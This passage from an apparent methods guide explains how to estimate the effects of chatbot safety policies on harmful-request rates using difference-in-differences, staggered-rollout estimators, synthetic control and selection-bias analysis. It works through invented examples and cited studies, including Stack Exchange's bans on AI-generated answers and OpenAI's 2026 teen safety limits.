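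The theorem is easy to misapply to chat logs. If the outcome is whether a conversation contains a harmful request, parallel trends holds for every transformation of the outcome if it holds for one, because a transformation only relabels the two possible values. This does not settle the choice between additive and proportional trends, because proportional trends compares ratios of group averages, not averages of transformed outcomes. The example with opposite signs could come from a log that records each conversation as a yes or no.

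Data from earlier months can show whether the two regions' rates changed by similar amounts or by similar percentages. Roth and Sant'Anna caution that parallel movement before a change is neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel movement after it. If neither the earlier data nor the likely causes give a reason to prefer one scale, the analyst should report results on both scales.

### Poisson models for rare requests

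Analysts often take the logarithm of the outcome to estimate an effect in percentage terms. Zero has no logarithm, so this fails for most users of a chat service, who send no harmful requests in a given month. A common workaround is to add 1 first, but the estimated effect then depends on the unit of measurement, so it can't be read as a percentage. For the bribery study, *Logs with zeros?* reports that this method gives an effect of −3.7 with bribes in meticais and −0.11 with the same bribes in thousands of dollars.

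Poisson regression avoids the problem by modelling the logarithm of the average count, which is defined even when many of the individual counts are zero:

expected harmful requests = conversations × exp(β₀ + β₁Dᵢ + β₂Postₜ + β₃(Dᵢ × Postₜ)).

For the two regions, exp(β₃) = (30/40)/(22/25) = 0.852, which is the 15% reduction found above. This ratio estimates the treated group's rate divided by the rate it would have had without the treatment, which *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (2019) calls the causal rate ratio.

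The model is named after the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. If proportional trends hold, the estimate of the ratio is sound even when the counts do not follow that distribution. The usual standard error, however, assumes that they do, and requests in a log are rarely independent.

### How precise the estimate is

Since harmful requests are rare, even a large log can leave much uncertainty. Suppose the service had one million conversations in each region in each month. The four rates then come from 400, 300, 250 and 220 harmful requests. If these arrive independently, the variance of each count is about equal to the count itself, and the variances add up when the analyst subtracts one rate from another. A million conversations are ten times 100,000, so the standard error of the estimate per 100,000 is

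√(400 + 300 + 250 + 220) / 10 ≈ 3.4.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of −7, from −13.7 to −0.3. The policy may have prevented anywhere from almost none to nearly 14 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations.

The before-and-after estimate is −10, with a standard error of 2.6 and an interval from −15.2 to −4.8. This interval is narrower than the difference-in-differences interval because it omits the comparison region's sampling error, but the estimate does not account for any change in the rate that would have happened anyway.

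On the proportional scale, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/400 + 1/300 + 1/250 + 1/220) ≈ 0.12, and the interval runs from a 33% reduction to an 8% increase. The same data therefore give a statistically significant effect on one scale but not the other, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on an interval that ends at −0.3.

A developer can do this calculation before the rollout. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of −7 at the usual 5% level, it needs a standard error of about 2.5, which requires roughly 1.9 million conversations per region per month.

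#### Several requests from one user

These figures assume that requests are independent, but one person may send many. If everyone who sent any harmful requests sent four in a month, 400 requests would come from 100 people. This would quadruple the variance and double the standard error to 6.8. The interval would run from −20.4 to 6.4, so the data would be compatible with a large reduction, no effect or a moderate increase. If a few users sent dozens each, the uncertainty would be even greater.

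Clustering by user, which requires account identifiers, corrects for this. It combines each user's conversations before measuring how much users vary, so 20 requests from one person no longer count as 20 independent pieces of evidence. It can also reduce the standard error, because users who send the same number of requests in both months add to the variation in each month's total but not to the variation in the change.

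#### Changes assigned to whole regions

Clustering by user is enough if the developer assigned the policy to each user separately, but in the example it assigned the policy to whole regions. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that clustering becomes a matter of study design when treatment is correlated within groups, as it is when everyone in a region gets the same policy. Roth and colleagues' rule of thumb is to cluster at the level at which treatment was independently assigned. In the example that level is the region, so there are only two clusters.

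Each region also has events of its own, such as a local news story or an exam season, and logging more conversations does not average out their effects. Suppose these events give each region's monthly change a standard deviation of 3 per 100,000, independently of the other region. They alone then give the difference between the two changes a standard deviation of about 4.2. Combining this with the sampling error of 3.4 gives a standard error of 5.4 and an interval from −17.7 to 3.7. With unlimited conversations, the interval would still run from −15.3 to 1.3.

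Two months of data from two regions cannot show whether 3 is the right figure. Roth and colleagues describe a method for small numbers of groups that uses a t-distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are groups. Two regions leave zero degrees of freedom, so the method gives no interval. Newer estimators do not solve this problem. In *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*, Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025) compared four recent methods by simulating a Hawaiian health insurer's payment programme, which reached whole groups of doctors at a time. The methods tended to do worse when there were few groups.

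More comparison regions would help, because their changes show how much a region's rate varies without the policy. In a permutation test, the analyst recalculates the estimate as if each region in turn had been the treated one, and checks whether the real estimate is extreme compared with the others. With 20 regions and one treated, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, which occurs when the real estimate is the most extreme of the 20. The test assumes that the developer was equally likely to choose any of the regions for treatment.

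With only two regions, the analyst can still cluster by user and treat local events as possible violations of parallel trends. The interval then covers sampling error but not local events, so the analyst has to judge separately how large their effects could have been. In the example, a local event that lowered the treated region's rate by 7 would account for the whole estimate. Baker and colleagues similarly cluster by county in their insurance study, although states made the decision. They acknowledge that this choice is controversial and that another view of uncertainty would justify clustering by state.

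## Rollouts in waves and the choice of comparison group

Developers often release a change in waves, for example one region a month, so that they can stop if something goes wrong. Economists call this staggered adoption. An analyst can learn more from it than from a single launch date, because regions still waiting for the change can serve as a comparison for those that have it. But the regression analysts long used for such data can badly understate a policy's effect, or even make a reduction look like an increase.

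Suppose the invented service introduces its stricter refusal policy in one region in month 2 and in another in month 3, while a third region keeps the old policy. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each region's flag rate would have stayed at its month 1 level without the new policy.

| Harmful requests per 100,000 conversations | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (policy from month 2) | 40 | 36 | 30 |
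| Wave 2 (policy from month 3) | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Third region (old policy throughout) | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In wave 1, the policy's effect grows from −4 in the first month to −10 in the second, perhaps because more users learn that asking is pointless. In wave 2, the effect in the first month is also −4. The three effects average −6.

### When an earlier wave becomes the comparison

The usual method was a two-way fixed effects regression:

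Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

As before, αᵢ is what stays the same over time in region i, and φₜ is what affects all regions equally in month t. Dᵢₜ is 1 when region i has the policy in month t and 0 otherwise. With two regions and two months, β is the difference-in-differences estimate. With several waves, β is an average of many such two-region comparisons, some of which use a region that already has the policy as the comparison group. Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife*, call these "forbidden comparisons".

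Here the forbidden comparison sets wave 2 against wave 1 between months 2 and 3:

(26 − 30) − (30 − 36) = −4 + 6 = +2.

The policy appears to have increased harmful requests in wave 2, although every true effect is a reduction. Wave 1's rate fell by 6 because the policy's effect there was growing, but the calculation treats this fall as a trend that wave 2 would have shared without the policy. Baker and colleagues show that, if parallel trends holds, the comparison gives wave 2's effect minus the change in wave 1's effect, here −4 − [−10 − (−4)] = +2. The comparison is therefore correct only if wave 1's effect stays constant. If that effect had faded from −10 to −4, the same comparison would have given −10 for wave 2, greatly exaggerating the policy's benefit.

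The bias in β depends on which other comparisons enter the average. With only the first two regions, β would be −1, the average of the forbidden comparison (+2) and the valid comparison of wave 1 with wave 2 between months 1 and 2 (−4). If wave 1's effect had grown to −14 instead of −10, β would have been +1, so a more effective policy would have looked harmful. Adding the third region brings β to −4, which still understates the reduction because the regression gives half of its weight to each wave's first-month effect and none to wave 1's second-month effect, which was the largest.

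Estimating a separate coefficient for each month since the policy began only partly solves the problem, because a similar bias remains if the effect develops differently across waves. Baker and colleagues advise against two-way fixed effects regressions for staggered rollouts. They note that the results may be close to those of better methods when many groups are untreated or effects barely change over time, but an analyst can confirm this only by calculating both.

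### Comparing only with regions still waiting

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a widely used remedy in 2021. The analyst first estimates a separate effect for each wave in each month, called a group-time effect:

ATT(g, t) = E[Yᵢₜ(g) − Yᵢₜ(∞) | Gᵢ = g].

Gᵢ is the month in which user i first gets the policy, Yᵢₜ(g) is the user's flag rate in month t if the policy starts in month g, and Yᵢₜ(∞) is the rate if it never starts. The analyst estimates the effect by taking the wave's change in flag rate from the month before its start to month t and subtracting the change over the same months among users still on the old policy in month t.

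| Group-time effect | Wave's change | Comparison group's change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1, month 2 | 36 − 40 = −4 | 0 (wave 2 and third region) | −4 |
| Wave 1, month 3 | 30 − 40 = −10 | 0 (third region) | −10 |
| Wave 2, month 3 | 26 − 30 = −4 | 0 (third region) | −4 |

The last step is to combine these estimates using weights that suit the question. A simple average gives −6. Weighting by the number of conversations would give the effect on the average conversation under the new policy. To see whether the effect grows, an analyst can instead average by time since the start, which gives −4 for the first month and −10 for the second.

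Such a series can mislead because the later averages come only from the earlier waves. If wave 2's effect had been −1, the first-month average would have been −2.5, and the effect would have seemed to grow by 7.5 when it grew by only 6 in the one region with two months of data. When this is a concern, Baker and colleagues suggest using the same waves for every average, which means discarding some estimates.

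The analyst must also decide whether the comparison group should include regions that will get the policy later or only those that never get it. Including later regions adds data, but parallel trends must then hold for them too, which is doubtful if a region's recent flag rate influenced when it was scheduled to get the policy. Using only regions that never get the policy avoids that problem, but they may be unusual in other ways. In their study of public health insurance, Baker and colleagues use all states that have not yet expanded it as the comparison group. Across four waves, they estimate that expansion changed adult deaths by an average of 0.03 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.7 to 3.8.

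In their data, the baseline also matters with a single wave. For the states that expanded insurance in 2014, the average effect over six years is −0.70 when the baseline is 2013. A two-way fixed effects regression gives −2.53 because its baseline is the average of all five years before the expansion. Using that average requires parallel trends in the earlier years as well.

### Once every region has the policy

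If the third region gets the policy in month 4, the analyst can't estimate an effect from that month on, because no region shows what would have happened without the policy. Karim and colleagues work through the same case, with three regions that start in periods 2, 3 and 4. They can estimate only three group-time effects, none of them for the last region.

Collecting more months of logs does not solve this problem. The developer could estimate wave 1's effect after one and two months and wave 2's after one month, but could not tell whether the effect lasted half a year. A two-way fixed effects regression would still produce an estimate from the later months, but only by using regions that already have the policy as comparisons. To measure a six-month effect, the developer has to leave at least one region on the old policy until six months after the first wave starts. The estimate also requires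 parallel trends over all six months, which is a stronger assumption than parallel trends over one month.

Restoring the old policy in one region would not necessarily recreate an untreated group, because users there may remember the refusals and ask less often for months. Methods for treatments that switch on and off often assume that past treatment has no effect on later outcomes, or that its effect ends after a set number of periods. Baker and colleagues explain in their appendix that an analyst can avoid these assumptions by treating each history of starts and stops as a separate group, but the groups soon become too numerous and too small. For example, there are already four possible histories over three months if nobody is treated in the first month.

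### Stack Exchange's bans on AI-generated answers

Bans on AI-generated content at Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities, show how much the choice of method can matter when a policy is staggered. Moderators in 18 communities introduced bans on different dates between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and April 2023. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) compared these communities with others that had no ban. They matched communities on eight characteristics, including age, subject and earlier activity, which left 15 with bans and 85 without. They then followed these communities weekly until 8 April 2023.

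The study's main outcomes are the number of questions and the share that received an accepted answer within eight hours, not harmful requests. The table gives the estimated effects, with standard errors in brackets. An increase of 0.13 in the logarithm is a rise of roughly 13%.

| Communities and method | Logarithm of weekly questions | Share answered within eight hours, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
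| All, two-way fixed effects | +0.130 (0.047) | −3.3 (1.5) |
| All, Callaway and Sant'Anna | +0.070 (0.069) | −2.3 (3.2) |
| Outside science and technology, two-way fixed effects | +0.224 (0.046) | −6.7 (2.5) |
| Outside science and technology, Callaway and Sant'Anna | +0.168 (0.081) | −11.4 (5.0) |

With two-way fixed effects, bans seem to increase questions and slow answers. With Callaway and Sant'Anna's better method, neither effect is statistically significant across all communities. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as robust, but this holds only for the communities outside science and technology. The overall result is uncertain. The better method's 95% confidence interval for questions runs from roughly a 6% fall to a 23% rise, so it does not rule out the original estimate of a 13% rise.

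Another weakness is that communities typically had only about five weeks of data before their own ban, because the data start on the day of ChatGPT's release. Ma and colleagues obtained similar results when they kept only the banning communities with at least a month of data before the ban.

A detector classified 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as AI-generated, and this share is the outcome closest to a flag rate. Before the bans, the share was similar in communities with and without them. Afterwards, it fell sharply in communities with a ban and rose slightly in the others. This is good evidence that the bans reduced detectable AI-generated answers. The rise in the other communities could reflect growing use of ChatGPT, but some users may also have started posting their AI-generated answers there because of the bans. In that case, the difference between the groups overstates how much the bans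 reduced such answers across the network.

### Few waves and few treated groups

The newer estimators correct the choice of comparisons, but they need many groups to measure uncertainty well. Karim and colleagues tested this with data on American women's earnings from 1979 to 1999. They invented laws that had no effect, assigned them to randomly chosen states in two waves, and counted how often a test at the 5% level detected an effect. A sound test would detect one about 5% of the time.

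| States with the invented law | All states in the sample | Usual standard errors | Cluster jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 early, 1 late | 8 | 30% | 9% |
| 1 early, 1 late | 32 | 38% | 16% |
| 4 early, 4 late | 32 | 12% | 6% |
| 8 early, 8 late | 32 | 8.5% | 5% |

When only two states had the law, adding untreated states made false positives more common. The bootstrap that Callaway and Sant'Anna propose performed about as badly as their usual standard errors.

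The cluster jackknife, which Karim and colleagues recommend, drops one state at a time, recalculates the overall effect and measures how much it moves. With H states, the variance is

[(H − 1)/H] × Σ (estimate without state h − full estimate)².

It needs several regions in each wave, so it would fail for the invented service. There, dropping wave 1 removes both of its effects from the average, and dropping the third region leaves no comparison in month 3. Even 30 groups can be too few. In simulations with 30 groups by Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues, one regression method's 95% intervals for group-time effects contained the true value only 60% to 85% of the time.

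These results are also a reason to be cautious about the Stack Exchange estimates. Only some of the 15 communities with bans are outside science and technology. The Callaway and Sant'Anna estimates for communities outside those fields are 2.1 and 2.3 standard errors from zero, so slightly larger standard errors would make both non-significant.

### Logs that misdate the change

All of these methods rely on the recorded start date. Suppose wave 2 is recorded as starting in month 3, but half of its users received the policy a month early through an app update. If the policy lowers a user's rate from 30 to 26 as soon as they receive it, wave 2's average rate is 28 in month 2 and 26 in month 3. The comparison group's rate is 25 in both months, so the estimated effect is (26 − 28) − (25 − 25) = −2, half the true effect of −4.

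The error also affects the estimate for wave 1, because wave 2 is already treated in month 2. Using wave 2 as an untreated comparison gives (36 − 40) − (28 − 30) = −2, again half the true effect. Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025), in *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation*, show that misdating biases two-way fixed effects estimates even when the policy has the same effect on everyone at all times. It also biases estimators designed for staggered rollouts.

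An analyst who infers the start date of a policy from the outcome is likely to get it wrong. Augustin and colleagues cite a study of capital punishment that dated reform to the first year without a recorded death sentence, although the law may have changed earlier. Similarly, an analyst without a rollout record might date a policy to the first month with many refusals. Recording the policy version that applied to each message would avoid this.

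As with anticipation, an earlier baseline solves the problem if the analyst knows how early the first users got the policy. Measured from month 1, wave 2's change is 26 − 30 = −4. Augustin and colleagues propose a correction that also replaces contaminated comparison groups, and a test to find those groups. The analyst first checks whether groups still waiting moved in parallel with groups that never get the policy, then whether a wave began to diverge from the waiting groups before its recorded start.

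They applied these methods to Indonesian schools that adopted computer-based exams between 2015 and 2019. The exams made cheating harder, but some schools appear to have curbed cheating before they switched, an estimated 15% or so in 2018 and up to 30% in 2019. For at least one wave, however, the tests also suggested that trends were not parallel even before this early response. A dated record of who received the policy is therefore more useful than inferring it from a test.

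### A request category the policy did not touch

When regions have different trends, requests that the policy does not cover can provide a second comparison. Suppose the flag rates in the two regions whose difference-in-differences estimate was −7 count only requests about violence and fraud, which the policy covers. The service also counts requests for spam, for which the refusal rules have not changed.

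| Change per 100,000 conversations | Treated region | Comparison region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and fraud (covered) | 30 − 40 = −10 | 22 − 25 = −3 | −7 |
| Spam (not covered) | 56 − 60 = −4 | 48 − 50 = −2 | −2 |
| Triple difference | | | −5 |

Spam requests fell by 2 more in the treated region, although the policy did not apply to them. If a local event such as a school holiday caused that extra fall and reduced violence and fraud requests by the same amount, the policy's effect was −5.

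*Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) states the assumption that, without the policy, the difference between the changes in covered and uncovered requests would have been the same in both regions. This assumption allows trends to differ between regions and between categories.

The policy must also not affect the spam count. If some refused users turned to spam and added 2 requests per 100,000 to the treated region's spam rate, that rate would have fallen to 54 without those requests. The corrected spam difference is −4 and the policy's true effect is −3, so the triple difference of −5 overstates the reduction. If refused users instead leave the service and stop sending spam requests too, the triple difference understates the reduction.

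The choice of scale matters here too. If a holiday cut every kind of request by 10%, a rate of 40 would fall by 4 but spam's rate of 60 would fall by 6, so subtracting the fall in spam would overcorrect by 2.

When the policy exempts some users rather than some requests, combining regions that are still waiting for the rollout can also create a false difference in trends between covered and exempt users. Suppose the policy covers free accounts and exempts paid ones, and two regions are still waiting. Requests fall by 6 on both types of account in the first region and stay the same on both in the second, so the two types have the same trend within each region. But if the first region has 80% of the free accounts and 20% of the paid ones, combining the regions gives a fall of 4.8 for free accounts and 1.2 for paid accounts. The difference of 3.6 comes entirely from where the accounts are. Ortiz-Villavicencio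 and Sant'Anna recommend estimating a separate triple difference with each waiting group, then taking a weighted average of the estimates.

### A single treated country or product

Sometimes a developer changes a safeguard in one country, perhaps because of a new law, and no other country has a similar trend in harmful requests. Synthetic control combines several untreated countries into a weighted average that matches the treated country's rates before the change. In this example, the safeguard changes in country A in month 4.

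| Harmful requests per 100,000 conversations | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 | 41 | 38 | 30 |
| Country B | 30 | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Country C | 70 | 62 | 56 | 48 |
| ¾ of B plus ¼ of C | 40 | 41 | 38 | 36 |

The weighted average matches country A in all three months before the policy and is 36 in month 4, so the estimated effect is 30 − 36 = −6. Difference-in-differences with a simple average of B and C would give (30 − 38) − (40 − 44) = −4.

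Synthetic control replaces the parallel trends assumption with a different one. In the version given in *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (Sun, Xie and Zhang, 2026), one set of weights on the comparison groups must reproduce the average outcome the treated group would have had without the policy in every period, including the period after the policy starts. Data from the earlier months can be used to rule out bad weights, but not to prove that good ones will keep working.

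A close fit is also less convincing when there are many countries and few months. In the example, month 1 alone determines the weights, so months 2 and 3 are a real check on them. With ten untreated countries and three months, many sets of weights could fit perfectly but give different estimates for month 4. Sun and colleagues require at least as many periods, including the treated one, as there are comparison groups. The traditional method also rules out negative weights, so it cannot reproduce a country whose flag rate is higher than all the others.

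Sun and colleagues combine difference-in-differences with synthetic control. In the example, difference-in-differences gives −8 with country B as the comparison and 0 with country C. Weighting these estimates by ¾ and ¼ gives −6. If parallel trends held for both countries, each estimate would be right on average, and so would any weighted average of the two. If parallel trends fails, the weighted estimate is still right when the synthetic control assumption holds. The method is designed for data with many individuals in each group and few periods, so it would suit a chat service with a short log. Sun and colleagues applied it to Alaska's 2003 minimum-wage increase and found no statistically significant immediate effect on family income.

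The same approach can compare one treated product with the developer's other products, as long as users whose requests are refused do not switch to those other products. But no set of weights can correct for an event after the change that affects only the treated country or product.

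## How the reason for a rollout breaks parallel trends

Parallel trends can fail even with a well-chosen comparison group, because a developer usually has a reason for treating one group first. The assumption fails if that reason predicts how the group's flag rate would have changed without the policy. In a July 2026 draft paper, Ghanem and colleagues work out which reasons are compatible with parallel trends and what else must be true in each case.

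### The selection theorem

Let i be a user, region or product that the developer could have chosen, and let ωᵢ be the information about it that influenced the choice. The theorem states that parallel trends holds for every rollout rule that depends only on ωᵢ and chance if and only if

E[Yᵢ₂(0) − Yᵢ₁(0) | ωᵢ] = E[Yᵢ₂(0) − Yᵢ₁(0)].

The left side is the average change without the policy among units with the same information, and the right side is that average among all units. Statisticians call this equality mean independence. It means that knowing ωᵢ does not help predict whether a unit's flag rate will change by more or less than average.

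Suppose the developer knows in which regions the school term is about to end. Without the policy, the flag rate would fall by 6 in those regions and by 2 in the others. The developer can predict this difference from the calendar, so the condition fails. If it applied the policy only in the regions where term was ending and compared them with the others, it would find a reduction of 4 even if the policy did nothing.

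The proof uses the same idea. Whenever the information predicts the change, a rule that selects the units with the lowest predicted change breaks parallel trends. If the information does not predict the change, sorting units by it cannot produce groups with different average changes.

The theorem covers all rules, so a failed condition does not prove that the developer's actual rule broke parallel trends. For example, a developer that knew the school calendar but treated half of each kind of region would still get the right answer. Other exceptions are less safe to rely on. Ghanem and colleagues point out that parallel trends may hold only through a coincidence between how heavily the developer weighs the future and how long shocks last, even when the analyst knows the exact form of the rule.

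| Information the developer used | What must be true without the policy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed traits, such as a region's language or usual level of misuse | Regions with different traits would change by the same average amount | Misuse is growing in one language |
| Last month's flag rate | Regions 15 above the average would, on average, stay 15 above it | Ordinary months follow bad ones |
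| The policy's effect and cost in each region | Regions with large and small effects would change by the same average amount | The policy does most where requests are about to rise |
| Anything at all, including next month's events | Every region would change by exactly the same amount | Any local event |

Ghanem and colleagues call the last row a "no-free-lunch" result. An analyst who assumes nothing about how the developer chose regions for the rollout has to assume that, without the change, flag rates in all regions would move in step. Data from the comparison group can disprove this. If the rates in three comparison regions changed by −1, −3 and −5, they did not move in step, and parallel trends cannot hold under every possible rule for choosing regions. It may still hold under the rule the developer used, so the analyst needs to find out what that rule was.

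The condition for fixed traits is the easiest to meet. It allows the developer to choose regions that always have more misuse, as long as those regions do not also have a different trend. The condition for last month's rate is much stricter:

E[Yᵢ₂(0) | Yᵢ₁(0)] = Yᵢ₁(0) + E[Yᵢ₂(0) − Yᵢ₁(0)].

A random walk satisfies it, because every surprise in a random walk is permanent. Flag rates rarely behave like that.

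If the team based the rollout on the policy's expected effects, the condition for parallel trends depends on how it formed that expectation. The table's row for expected effects applies if the team somehow knew the policy's true effect in each region. If the team forecast the effects from fixed traits, the condition for fixed traits applies. If it used recent flag rates, the stricter condition applies.

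### Mean reversion

Ghanem and colleagues also derive the size of the error when the stricter condition fails. Suppose that a share ρ of each region's distance from the average lasts until the next month. The bias of difference-in-differences is then

(ρ − 1) × (treated group's earlier rate − comparison group's earlier rate) + S,

where S is the difference between the two groups' new shocks in the later month. S is zero on average if the developer could not foresee those shocks.

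In the two-region example, the treated region started at 40 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations and the comparison region at 25, a gap of 15. Suppose the developer chose the treated region because of a temporary surge in abuse, and 40% of the gap would have remained a month later without the policy. The bias is then (0.4 − 1) × 15 = −9, which is larger in magnitude than the estimate of −7. Without the policy, the treated region's rate would have been 6 above the comparison region's later rate of 22, or 28. Its actual rate was 30, so the policy added 2 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations.

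| Share of the gap that persists | Bias | Policy's true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −7 |
| 80% | −3 | −4 |
| 53% | −7 | 0 |
| 40% | −9 | +2 |

The gap may be only partly temporary. If the treated region is always 10 above the comparison region and a surge added another 5, the initial gap is 15. If 40% of the surge remains later, the gap would fall to 12 without the policy, which is 80% of its initial size, so the bias is −3.

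Mean reversion can also look like a policy gradually taking effect. If the whole gap is temporary and 80% of it remains from one month to the next, the bias is −3 after one month, −5.4 after two and −7.3 after three. An analyst might mistake this pattern for users slowly learning not to make harmful requests.

#### Estimating persistence

With logs from enough regions or users, an analyst can estimate ρ. Ghanem and colleagues suggest measuring either how strongly rates in the last month before the policy depended on rates the month before that, or how persistent rates were in the comparison group over the same months as the policy. Neither estimate is certain to match the persistence the treated group would have had without the policy, so it makes sense to try a range of values of ρ.

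If the developer looked only at last month's flag rate, the analyst can replace difference-in-differences with an estimate that allows for partial persistence. This subtracts only the part of the earlier gap that would have lasted:

(30 − 22) − 0.4 × (40 − 25) = +2.

An earlier baseline month is less reliable here than it was for anticipation. Suppose the two regions had equal rates before the surge. From then to the later month, the gap grew from 0 to 8, so the policy appears to have added 8. The error is now +6, because 6 of the surge remained after the policy began. The earlier baseline works only if the surge would have ended by the later month.

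A large gap between the groups before a rollout can badly bias the estimate even when most of the gap would have persisted. Ghanem and colleagues reanalyse the expansion of American public health insurance, for which the simple estimate was −2.6 deaths per 100,000 adults. Before the expansion, the death rate was 53.7 per 100,000 lower in the expanding states than in the others. If 95% of that gap would have persisted, the bias is (0.95 − 1) × (−53.7) = +2.7, about as large as the estimate. Adjusting for differences in income, poverty, unemployment and the make-up of the population cuts the gap to 3.5, and the same persistence gives a bias of 0.2. For a chat service, choosing comparison regions with a similar flag rate limits the bias in the same way.

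### Rollouts after a spike or a public incident

Launching a policy in a region because abuse has spiked there is the clearest case of choosing on past outcomes. If the spike would have faded anyway, the bias is negative and the policy looks more effective than it was. The bias can also be positive if abuse would have kept rising. Suppose a new jailbreak was spreading in the treated region and would have pushed its rate from 40 to 50 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations, but the policy brought the rate to 30. The policy then prevented 20 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations, and the estimate of −7 misses most of that benefit. Determining the sign of the bias therefore requires knowing what caused the spike.

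A public incident is a weaker signal because it may not coincide with a high flag rate. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced limits on what ChatGPT tells users about weapons and past mass attacks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) links the announcement to growing scrutiny of AI companies. The state of Florida and seven families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had sued OpenAI earlier that year, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). These reports are evidence that the company was under pressure, but they don't show that requests about weapons had surged.

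The bias from mean reversion is smaller when the developer responds slowly. If 40% of a spike of 15 remains after each month, less than 1 is left after three months. If the developer makes the change at that point, the baseline month is almost normal, and the bias is about −0.6 instead of −9. News coverage of a trial or an anniversary can bring the bias back, though, if it sends curious users to the chatbot just before the change.

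### Rollouts to the riskiest users

One person's behaviour usually fluctuates more than a whole region's, so mean reversion can be severe when a developer selects individual users. Suppose the invented service pauses the accounts of users who sent at least three harmful requests in a week. These users averaged 5 that week, while other users who sent any averaged 1. If 30% of this gap of 4 would have persisted without the pause, it would have shrunk to 1.2 anyway, and difference-in-differences would overstate the pause's effect by 2.8 requests per user.

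OpenAI's October plans include rules of this kind. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. Many of these users would have been calmer the following week even without these measures, so the bias is likely to be negative, except for users who were becoming steadily more dangerous.

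The warnings about child sexual abuse material that OpenAI added in November 2026 also depend on what a user has just done. Newsroom America reports that, along with the warning, ChatGPT removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions or closure. A user who loses a day of access has less time to send harmful requests that week, even if the warning doesn't change their intentions. To measure deterrence, an analyst should start counting requests when access returns.

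An analyst could sensibly compare users who made a first attempt in October, just before the warnings began, with users who made one after the launch, following each user for 30 days. Both groups would revert towards their usual behaviour. ChatGPT already blocked such requests before November, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), so the comparison would measure the effect of adding the warning and pause to a block.

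### Rollouts to a predicted age group

OpenAI's limits on practical information about weapons and security systems apply to teenagers even without signs of violent intent. Age is nearly fixed, so the October rule for teens looks safer for difference-in-differences than the rule for users with warning signs. An analyst could compare teens with adults if both groups' flag rates would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

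Teenagers' and adults' flag rates may not follow parallel trends, because teenagers' use follows school terms, exams and holidays more closely. The direction of the bias depends on the months compared. Data from the previous year can help correct for it. Suppose teens' flag rate usually falls by 4 more than adults' between October and December. An estimate of −7 for those months then shrinks to −3. For ChatGPT, however, late 2025 would be a poor guide to the usual seasonal difference. Curry (2025) reports in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* that OpenAI introduced new rules for users under 18 that December, together with its GPT-5.2 model.

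The group can also change over time, because OpenAI does not rely on stated birthdays alone. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, the company's system estimates age from signals such as behaviour and can later switch an account to the teen version if new evidence suggests the user is under 18. Adults it misclassifies can confirm their age and leave the group.

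Adults who want information about weapons have the most reason to leave the teen group. When they leave, the teen group's flag rate falls and the adult group's rises, even though nobody's requests have changed. This makes the limits look more effective than they are. An analyst can avoid the problem by keeping each account in the group that the system predicted for it on a date before the announcement. The estimate is then the effect of being predicted to be a teen on that date, including the effect on people who later left the teen group. The cutoff at 18 also makes a regression discontinuity possible.

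### Rollouts to one model or price tier

If a safeguard is released with a new model, that model has no earlier flag rate for comparison. The analyst has to follow users instead, and users choose when to switch. People who enjoy testing a model's limits may switch in the first week. If their interest would have faded anyway, the bias is negative. Any change in teenagers' requests after OpenAI's rules of December 2025 could also reflect what GPT-5.2 was good at.

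When a rollout differs by price tier, growth in one tier is often the main threat to parallel trends. Suppose the invented service adds a safeguard to free accounts only, at the same time as a promotion increases ordinary free conversations by 25%. If the number of harmful requests stays the same, the free tier's flag rate falls from 40 to 32. With a stable paid tier as the comparison, the difference-in-differences estimate is −8 even though the safeguard had no effect. A shrinking free tier would produce the opposite error. Counting harmful requests per account that was active before the promotion avoids this bias.

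The team may choose the first product for a reason that has little to do with its users, such as how easy it is to update. In that case, Ghanem and colleagues' condition requires only that ease of updating does not predict the trend. This is plausible, but the team should check that the product that is easiest to update is not also the newest, which would be growing fastest.

### Rollouts to regions under legal pressure

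A government may press a developer to make a safety change because of one shocking case or because a problem is growing. A temporary spike in harmful requests would have faded anyway, which biases the estimated effect negatively, while steady growth would have continued, which biases it positively. If the pressure comes from a fixed trait, such as a state's politics, parallel trends requires only that, without the rollout, harmful requests in states with those politics would have changed by the same average amount as in other states.

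Several reasons often apply at once. Ghanem and colleagues cite a survey of American governors about whether to expand public health insurance, in which the governors mentioned budgets, their residents' health and the benefits they expected. A company's lawyers, engineers and safety staff could also have different reasons for choosing the same country. The analyst should then use the condition that covers all the information behind those reasons, which is stricter than the condition for any one part of it.

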